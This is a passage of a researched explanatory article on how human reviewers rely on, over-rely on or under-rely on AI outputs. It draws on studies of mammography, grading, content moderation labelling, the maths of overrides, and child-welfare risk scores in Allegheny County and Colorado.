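Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, up from 21% when they read the same cases without AI. Automation bias would predict the opposite. In one of these cases, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did so after the tool had flagged three areas with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured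 them.

Readers therefore became less inclined to call a woman back for more tests in both groups of cases. A general shift in that direction between the two rounds would produce the same pattern, and the design can't rule it out because the unaided round always came first. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) offers some evidence against this explanation, since the researchers told Hall that gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. The readers also had little experience of working with AI.

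*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes another mammogram experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the (corresponding) figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

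Neither set of figures is an estimate of how much harm AI does in a clinic, where a good system makes far fewer errors. In the 12-reader eye-tracking study, the radiologists did better overall with AI. They looked longer at the areas with abnormalities and covered less of the rest of the breast. That saves effort when the model points to the right place, but makes it easier to overlook a cancer somewhere else.

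### Marks from a colleague or an AI

Some of what looks like deference to AI may be deference to any earlier decision, including a person's. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that separated the two. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A random half were told that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an AI had.

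The mark of 5 was always three points off. A list next to the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct, and each correct answer was worth two points. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

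| | Average distance, human label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harsh (fair mark 8)** | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 |
| **Lenient (fair mark 2)** | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 |

With the harsh mark, the distance was 22% larger under the AI label in a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for subject and county alone gives a difference of 0.264 points. The direction is consistent, but the size of the effect depends noticeably on the adjustments.

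With the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise, and the plausible range includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks. The larger problem with lenient marks was that teachers ended up further from the fair mark whichever label they saw.

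Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed more competent, and they attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability. This explanation is weak because teachers in their study rated human graders as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient cases, which should have made them defer less to the AI. The teachers also gave those ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying that mark.

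Radiologists in a French study showed the opposite tendency. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings of mammograms from 220 women. Each first reading came from either an AI or another radiologist, and the researchers disclosed which in a random half of the cases. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. Disclosing the source, whether AI or human, raised the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

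The radiologists applied their extra scrutiny mostly to the AI's false alarms. Their catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. They cleared 63% of the false alarms caused by one harmless type of calcium deposit but only 21% of those caused by benign masses. For AI and human first readings together, the study's counts give an overall catch rate of 48% and a false override rate of 5%. Checking raised the accuracy of the AI's readings from 74.0% to 80.8%, still below the 85.0% that the same radiologists reached when a colleague had read first.

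The French radiologists received a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes before they began. The Greek teachers learned nothing about their supposed AI except that it had given the mark. That may explain why the results differ, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

### Evidence that reviewers miss and evidence that they disregard

A teacher who left the 5 in place may not have looked at the list of correct answers, or may have counted them and trusted the AI anyway. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system, or its silence, without checking contrary evidence that was easily available to them. In the strong form, they follow it despite knowing about that evidence.

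Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated support system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no support, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. The mammogram readers' reduced searching also fits the weak form.

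The evidence cited for the strong form is a game in which players saw a partner's record and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an AI advised cooperation. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues also count the 38 reversals in the pathology experiment as strong automation bias, because the pathologists had already reached the right answer on their own. One objection is that an unsure pathologist may be rational to defer to a system that has been helpful before. They reply that trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The officer knows that the AI's training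 data contained few such applicants, yet accepts its high-risk score because the AI is usually right.

The loan officer seems biased, because there was a specific reason to distrust the score in this case. It is harder to call the pathologists biased. Their estimates became more accurate on average when they gave the AI's numbers substantial weight, and they had no indication of which numbers were wrong. Anyone who sensibly follows imperfect advice will sometimes abandon a correct answer, and if we call only those cases biased, we are judging the decision by its result.

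The two forms of bias require different changes to the review process. Asking for a judgment before showing the output, or placing the evidence next to it, can help reviewers who don't look at the evidence. These changes do much less for reviewers who look and then defer to the model. Those reviewers need to know where the model tends to fail. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude from both forms cases where an unreasonable workload makes checking impractical. By that standard, a moderator with a few seconds per post may be showing neither form of bias, and the remedy is to allow more time.

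### Whether explanations help

If reviewers defer because they cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, an explanation might help. Researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). They had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a competition for social innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to accept or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

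Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than people working alone to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions, whether they saw only the recommendation or an explanation as well. Explanations made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but didn't improve their decisions further.

A newer version of the paper is more negative. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in this version, the AI's recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. People who read the explanations rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced, because they made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly rejecting the AI's advice. The panel's opinion is an imperfect ground truth for early-stage ideas, since nobody yet knows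 which would have succeeded.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 320 members of the public. Participants used a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanation appeared word by word to encourage them to read it. None of the explanations meaningfully changed accuracy. People who saw one followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

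Explanations can also make people override more without making them better at it. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which an AI guessed from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. When the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" rather than words about the job, participants suspected gender bias and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the guess, but their overrides were no more accurate.

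*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is the one clear exception among these experiments. It compared four ways of presenting the AI's answers to logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Found the right answer when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
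| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Judging by the figures, the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers did worse than if they had simply copied them, while people who saw the language model's explanations did considerably better than the AI.

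The difference probably arises because LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text and notice where the argument fails. A reader can't check an explanation of why a student will probably fail a course in the same way, because the table of facts doesn't settle the question. If this is right, explanations should help a moderator more when they quote the words in a post that break a particular rule than when they describe the post as generally hostile. The design of the explanation matters too. *Contrastive Explanations* cites fact-checking research in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when they saw the evidence both for and against a claim.

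### Reviewers who give the model too little weight

The best evidence of under-reliance among professionals comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays. They sometimes saw the AI's probability for each disease, sometimes the patient's clinical history (including vital signs, lab results and the treating doctor's reasons for the X-ray), sometimes both and sometimes neither. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists supplied the ground truth.

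The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists adjusted their probability estimates towards the AI's, but not as far as its accuracy justified. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

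The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both have looked at the same X-ray. Radiologists also give the AI too little weight, but the researchers show mathematically that if this were their only mistake, seeing the AI's opinion would always improve their diagnoses, only by less than it should.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of disease before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of disease, and the AI gives the same estimate. If their evidence were independent, the radiologist should multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of disease. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds nothing and the chance is still 75%. A reviewer who generally gives the AI too little weight can therefore still become too confident when it agrees, by counting the same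 evidence twice.

The same habit can also look like over-reliance in one experiment and under-reliance in another. A pathologist might estimate 20%, see an AI estimate of 40% and settle on 30%. If the true figure is 20%, the AI has made a correct estimate worse, which looks like automation bias. If the true figure is 40%, the pathologist has given good advice too little weight. Experiments with many AI errors, such as those on mammograms, mostly reveal over-reliance, while Agarwal and colleagues measured performance over an ordinary mix of cases.

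Still, some conditions make one failure more likely than the other. People tend to follow a wrong model when finding the contrary evidence takes effort, as when they must search a whole mammogram for something the AI hasn't marked. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that this tendency is stronger when a system recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis. In one simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

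The radiologists' results and the fact-checking experiment on routing both suggest that people are more likely to rely too little on a model when they are confident in their own opinion. Experience has less consistent effects. It reduced reliance among the pathologists and partly protected radiologists from invented AI errors, but in a 1998 study experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

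Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment correctly, it is better to leave most cases to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. Clinical history, which the AI had never seen, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses. A moderator might similarly benefit from reading the rest of the conversation around a post, which a classifier that scores each post separately does not use.

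## Labelling model outputs and recording reasons

After reading a case, the reviewer records a judgment. A full annotation consists of a verdict, the policy clause that applies, a reason and the reviewer's level of confidence. Organisations use annotations to settle the case, score the model and train the next one.

A reviewer's verdict is enough to decide whether a post stays up, but evaluating the model also requires the reason for the verdict. If a classifier removes a post as hate speech and the reviewer keeps it down because it is spam, the verdicts match even though the classifier mislabelled the post. A new model trained on that match may learn to make the same mistake.

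Reasons also show what needs fixing. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. When the same widely viewed item keeps turning up as a violation, policy experts decide whether the policy is unclear and needs rewriting, the item is a new kind of threat that needs enforcement, or the label is wrong and becomes an example for improving the labelling model.

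Moderators often leave the reason out. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied moderation logs from Reddit, where volunteers moderate separate communities called subreddits. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs had a reason the researchers could interpret.

### One comment through a label scheme

The writer of one comment in those logs introduced themselves as a "fellow europoor" and joked about keeping their body fat until spring. An automated filter for racist language removed the comment because of the word "europoor", internet slang for a supposedly poor European. The moderators later reversed the removal. Two moderators who disagreed about it might have filled in a full annotation like this:

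| | Restores the comment | Keeps it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | Filter was wrong | Filter was right |
| **Policy clause** | Racism rule does not apply | Racism rule |
| **Reason** | Writer is joking about themselves | Word mocks people for where they come from |
| **Confidence** | High | Low |

Both moderators have the same rule in mind but disagree about whether it covers a mocking word that writers apply to themselves. If the rule doesn't address this, a code for policy gaps, like the one Bachar and colleagues gave their moderation model, fits better than either verdict.

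If the moderator who restores the comment records only "allow", a model trained on that label could learn that "europoor" is harmless and miss it when someone uses it as an insult. If the moderator also records the reason, developers know to add examples of people aiming the word at someone else.

### When correcting an error takes extra work

Each extra field takes time to fill in, and labelling tools often add fields when the reviewer disagrees with the model. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how this affects the labels. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote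 the AI's answers themselves to control the errors.

Each participant checked the AI's answers for ten tables. A random half had to type in the right figure whenever they marked an answer as wrong, but could accept an answer with one click. The other half never had to supply a figure. The researchers also varied whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus. They scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong answer.

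People who had to supply the right figure missed more errors, as Beck and colleagues had predicted, because accepting an answer had become the easier choice. But they also rejected fewer correct answers, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The requirement made no difference to accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Beck and colleagues describe the result as reduced engagement, but they measured how many corrections people made, not how much attention they paid. The drop in false rejections suggests the requirement may even have made some people check more carefully. Someone who looks for a better figure and can't find one may realise that the AI was right. Reducing false rejections would matter more in an ordinary queue. More than half of the scored answers in the experiment were wrong, whereas with a model that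 is right 90% of the time, reviewers have many more chances to reject a correct output.

The researchers suggest splitting the work so that one group judges whether each answer is right and another corrects the wrong ones. A simpler option is to ask reviewers to give a reason for either verdict, so that neither is quicker to record.

The bonus and the first three answers had no meaningful effect. People with a sceptical view of AI were more accurate than people who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors, but the researchers measured these attitudes for less than half of the participants. The type of error made a much larger difference. People caught 82% of errors such as miscopied digits, but 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the written rules for what counts as a valid figure. Every participant saw AI answers, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors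 people would have made on their own.

### Agreement that the software produces

Review software can also fill in the label. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anoki checks AI-generated video ads for online shops. AI models called judges look for defects in each 15-second ad, and reviewers check their findings. The label scheme has six questions, covering the product, scene quality, pronunciation, script, sound and captions. Most answers identify a scene, line or caption and the kind of problem, which determines the editing tool that opens.

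If a judge has found a problem, its finding appears inside the relevant question. Reviewers can accept the finding with a thumbs up, which copies it into their answer, or reject it with a thumbs down. When they accepted a finding about the product, they kept the judge's description of the problem 91% of the time, so most of the reasons recorded for product defects came from the judge.

Five reviewers checked 120 ads this way and accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, such as a wrong colour or a garbled label. But when people labelled a separate set of 120 scenes without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of its flags were right.

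The reviewers' 75% acceptance rate may not mean that they accepted many false findings, because the judge's precision also depends on how common defects are. In the blind set, the judge flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 sound ones, or 47% of all scenes. It flagged 70% of the scenes in the 120 ads, and Agarwaal and colleagues interpret the higher rate as a sign that those ads had more defects. If the judge caught defects and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the blind set, about 65% of the scenes in the ads were defective and 84% of its flags were right. The reviewers would then have been slightly too strict.

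A second experiment suggests the opposite. Two reviewers went through 60 of the ads with the judges' findings hidden and, on average, marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes. With the findings on screen, a majority of reviewers had marked it as wrong in 58% of the same scenes. One of the two took part in both rounds, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without. The judge had flagged 68% of these scenes, so if 26% was the true share of defective scenes, at most 38% of its flags were right.

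The findings probably helped reviewers notice some real defects, but reviewers probably also followed some false findings. The reviewer who did both rounds got faster and less thorough while the findings were hidden. Their median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes over the first 20 ads to 1.5 over the last 20, and the share of scenes they marked fell from 25% to 12%, so they probably missed some real defects. But haste doesn't explain the whole gap, since only 35% of scenes were marked even in the hidden reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes. The company has no careful blind labels for these ads, which would show how much of the gap was over-reliance.

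The findings also made reviewers agree with each other more. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the share of cases on which two people agree and *E* is the share expected if each labelled at random at their usual rate. Two reviewers who each mark 10% of posts at random will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave the post unmarked. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

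Reviewers who saw the findings agreed more about whether the product was wrong (kappa 0.61) than the two who worked without them (kappa 0.17). The comparison is rough because the groups were different and the higher figure uses a version of kappa for more than two people. Much of the higher agreement probably came from everyone seeing the same findings. Organisations often treat high agreement as evidence that their labels are reliable, but reviewers can also agree because they all accepted the same false flag.

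### Moderators who disagree with one another

So far, "wrong" has meant that a label differs from a known correct answer, but content moderators often disagree about that answer. Alipour and colleagues studied Reddit logs of 4.3 million actions from 24 subreddits over five years. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took conflicting actions, such as removing a comment and then restoring it.

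The researchers describe about one case in seven as disputed, but they calculated this as a share of actions, of which disputed cases made up 13.5%. Each disputed comment involves at least two actions, so on these numbers at most about 8% of comments were in dispute. Other communities may have fewer disputes. The 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, most covered political or controversial subjects, and the researchers selected ones with enough disputes to study.

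Almost half of the disputes (46%) involved a bot. The paper also reports that 87% of disputes began with a bot's action and ended with a person's. Both figures can't describe the same set of disputes if the other 54% involved only people, so the exact share is uncertain. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a person usually restored it. One filter for a banned topic removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a mistake people can correct without debating the policy.

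Disputes between people are harder. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, while breaches of formatting rules were mostly undisputed. Whether a comment is trolling depends on the writer's intent, which may not be clear from the text.

The researchers treated the last action taken on each comment as the correct answer. This is practical, but the last moderator to act isn't necessarily right. Moderators who reversed a colleague had only 51 days more experience on average, and some may have prevailed because they had more authority. An "undisputed" decision may also be wrong, since only one moderator acted on most comments.

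These labels also affect models' scores. Llama 70B, an older open model, did little better than guessing on cases where people disagreed. Some of those failures may be real misreadings, but an answer that matches the overruled moderator's also counts as wrong.

### Users, an AI system and professionals

Different groups can also apply different standards to the same post. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared three groups' judgements of ten real comments from the website AOL, two each for violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. OpenWeb, which runs the comment software, asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up. Its AI system and paid moderators had already judged the comments during their normal work.

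The AI published seven of the ten comments and held three for approval. The professionals allowed five. They agreed with the AI on six of the ten comments. Users chose to leave a comment up 66% of the time.

Users agreed with the AI in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%. But users and the AI both favoured publishing, so they would have agreed 56% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was very low both between users and the AI (0.19) and between users and professionals (0.09).

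The users' reasons explain part of the disagreement. In 38% of the decisions to publish, users said the comment was not toxic, and in another 35% they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. A "publish" label doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but reviewers can record the difference if they are asked separately whether a comment breaks a norm and whether the platform should remove it. Users can also agree on removal for different reasons, since only 51% of the decisions to remove a comment named the category it was supposed to represent.

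Barnoy argues against treating the professionals as a neutral standard, because their job includes applying the publisher's rules and managing its legal and reputational risks. Their labels can be used to test whether a model follows the publisher's policy, while users' labels are better evidence of what the community will tolerate. The study can't show how large such differences usually are, because it covers only ten comments, shown to volunteers without the surrounding conversation, in a survey that OpenWeb ran itself.

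### When reviewed labels train the next model

Organisations often use the labels from review to test and train their next model, so reviewers' mistakes can carry over. In the earlier example, the model gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. Of the 85 labels that are wrong after review, 40 are missed errors and 45 are false overrides.

Suppose a new model gets all 1,000 decisions right. Measured against the reviewed labels, it appears to be 91.5% accurate. The old model, which the reviewers overrode 105 times, appears to be 89.5% accurate, so the measured improvement is two percentage points when the real improvement is ten.

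With a catch rate of 40%, the result reverses, and the old model scores 91.5% while the perfect one scores 89.5%. If *e* is the old model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the old model's apparent error rate is

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*,

and the perfect model's is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The old model therefore looks better than a perfect one whenever reviewers catch fewer than half of its errors, however rarely they override it wrongly. The French radiologists who checked first readings of mammograms caught 48% of the errors.

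A new model trained on these labels learns the missed errors as correct answers and may repeat them with more confidence. Confidence-based routing would then send fewer of those cases to a person.

### Blind labels, several labellers and expert reference sets

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output. An organisation can then estimate how often its usual labels are wrong and correct its totals. Suppose that 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule, and that a labelling model catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true one, and more than half of the flagged content is harmless. If blind labels reveal these error rates, the standard correction is

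true rate = (measured rate − false flag rate) / (share of violations caught − false flag rate),

which gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong.

According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest uses a language model to produce such labels and has people check a random sample. It keeps this measurement separate from the models that enforce its rules. Those models' risk scores help choose which items to label but are never used as labels.

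Blind labels contain mistakes as well. For the blind set of video ads, kappa between pairs of labellers was about 0.51, and the researchers dropped 26 of the 146 scenes because the votes were split. This probably removed many of the hardest scenes, so the judge's results on the remaining scenes may not apply to hard ones.

Asking several people to label the same item helps less than one might expect. If three people each caught 75% of violations and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would catch 84%, a gain of nine percentage points. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority vote of three non-expert reviewers caught only four points more of the adult content in a test set than a single reviewer did. The paper gives only the differences, not the underlying rates, but such a small gain suggests that the reviewers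 often miss the same items.

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most reviewers share. Pinterest therefore scores both reviewers and models against a reference set labelled by policy specialists. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way and need retraining on that point. Disagreement among reviewers may mean that the policy is unclear or that the training failed. Because the specialists' time is limited, Tian and colleagues use a model to pick new items that differ from those already in the set. Reference sets can also supply seeded cases.

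Reference labels go out of date when the policy changes, so Pinterest links every label to a version of the policy. After a change, specialists relabel the existing set under the new rules, and comparing the old and new labels shows which content the new rules treat differently. The company then scores everyone against the new labels only. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly applied the new policy could appear to be making errors.

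A reference set makes an organisation's labels more consistent, but it doesn't resolve the kind of disagreement Barnoy found. Specialists could decide that a racism rule does not cover words people use about themselves, which would give moderators a correct answer for the "europoor" comment. Some users would still think the specialists were wrong. Keeping each reviewer's vote alongside the specialists' label lets the organisation see where such disagreement is common.

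## Overriding the model

An override, unlike an annotation, changes the decision itself, so it can correct an error or create one. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer overrides 60% of the wrong decisions and 4% of the right ones, which corrects 30 errors but introduces 38 new ones. That leaves 58 wrong decisions, eight more than if nobody had reviewed them.

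### The break-even false override rate

Good and bad overrides cancel out when *e* × *c* = (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The break-even false override rate is therefore

*f* = *e* × *c* / (1 − *e*).

In the example, that is 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.95, or about 3.2%. The reviewer is above it by less than one percentage point, a difference too small to notice by watching them work.

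If leaving one of the model's errors in place does *k* times as much damage as a false override, the break-even rate is *k* times as high. Equivalently, overrides do more good than harm if more than 1 / (1 + *k*) of them are right. An organisation can estimate the share that are right by having experts recheck a sample of overrides, without knowing how many errors its reviewers missed.

| Cost of a missed error compared with a false override | Break-even false override rate | Share of overrides that must be right |
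|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.6% | 83% |
| Half | 1.6% | 67% |
| Equal | 3.2% | 50% |
| Twice | 6.3% | 33% |
| Five times | 15.8% | 17% |

The direction of an override often determines which of these harms applies. Suppose that, on a child-abuse hotline, failing to investigate a child in danger is five times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. When a reviewer investigates families the model would have left alone, only about one in six of those overrides has to be right for them to do more good than harm, but when a reviewer closes cases the model would have investigated, about five in six have to be right. An override rate that combines both directions can't show whether reviewers are helping.

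### A risk score for child-abuse reports

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score on its child welfare hotline since August 2016. A call worker takes a report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse. The county investigates a little under half of the rest, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff choose which. The tool uses records of past contact with child welfare, the courts and other services to produce a score from 1 to 20. The current version predicts the risk that the authorities will remove a child from the home within two years.

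*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the rules for acting on the tool's score. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and closing the case requires a supervisor's explicit approval. For some low scores the tool recommends no investigation, but workers can still investigate without such approval.

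A fault in the first version gave researchers an unusual chance to see how workers treated wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros for families that had a history, so the score on the screen differed from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores for reports made between August 2016 and December 2017 and compared them with what workers did.

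Workers overrode the tool in 34% of the cases it flagged for mandatory investigation, and in 43% of those it flagged only because of the fault. They therefore had some ability to tell wrong flags from correct ones, but it was limited. If fewer than about 40% of the flags were wrong, most of the overrides were of flags that the corrected model would also have raised. Many of those overrides may still have been sensible, because a family can have a high score and a trivial complaint against it.

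Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The caseworkers who then visited the families do not see the score. They opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This is better evidence than agreement with the corrected score, because it depends on what someone found at the home.

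De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that workers coped with the fault largely because they could still open the original records, which showed the missing history. The workers had also learned the job before they had the tool, so the study can't show whether people who have the score from their first day would do as well.

### Racial gaps in who gets investigated

If a model's errors fall more heavily on one group, overrides may reduce or increase the harm. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions in Allegheny County with what would have happened if the county had followed the model's score alone. The county then sent the researchers better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022)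 repeated the analysis.

On the corrected figures, following the score alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of the Black children reported and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the score investigated 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, a gap of 7.1 points. The comparison is slightly biased against the tool, because following the score alone would also have led to more investigations overall. But investigating only the cases flagged as mandatory, about a quarter of the total, would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points.

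The correction reversed another result. In the original analysis, the score alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the new one, the workers were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because the tool predicts removals, and the county is more likely to remove a child whose family it investigates. The decision to investigate therefore affects the outcome used to judge it.

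The tool probably did not make the county's decisions less equal. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, compared about 80,000 reports from before and after its introduction and found that the gap in investigation rates fell by about three points, from about 11. Most of the change came from high-scoring cases, where the default to investigate applies. Stapleton and colleagues, who used a shorter period and counted children instead of reports, found almost no change, from 7.8 points to 7.1. The gap was also smaller with workers and the score together than with the score alone.

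### What the workers knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine of Allegheny's call workers and four supervisors. How much these workers relied on the score depended partly on whether they had information about a family that the model lacked, and on what they believed the tool could do. They were also aware of organisational pressure around its use, and of a mismatch between its predictions and their decisions. The tool predicts whether a court will remove the child within the next two years, while the worker has to decide whether today's allegation justifies a visit.

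One worker checked the criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs. According to GroupLens (2022), a research lab that summarised the racial disparity study, the worker thought a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". We can't determine from interviews whether this was good judgment about the family or whether the worker discarded something that does predict harm.

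Better evidence on outcomes comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could see the tool's score, from 1 to 20, only for a random half of households. The tool made no recommendation, and nobody needed permission to disregard the score.

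Children from households in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These effects are plausible, but the estimates are imprecise.

Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring families more often when they could see the score. They seem to have chosen better among families with the same score. Without the tool, children who would have scored 20 but were not investigated later had about 0.6 standard deviations more hospital visits of these kinds than average. With the tool, the figure was about 0.1, so overriding a high score was safer when the team could see it.

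Grimon and Mills think this happened because the score summarised the family's past, which let the team concentrate on its current situation. The model did not use the new allegation. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in their notes. Almost all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where teams recorded uncertainty. The researchers also estimate that requiring investigations of high-scoring families would have added little, because the teams were already finding most of the children in that group who came to harm.

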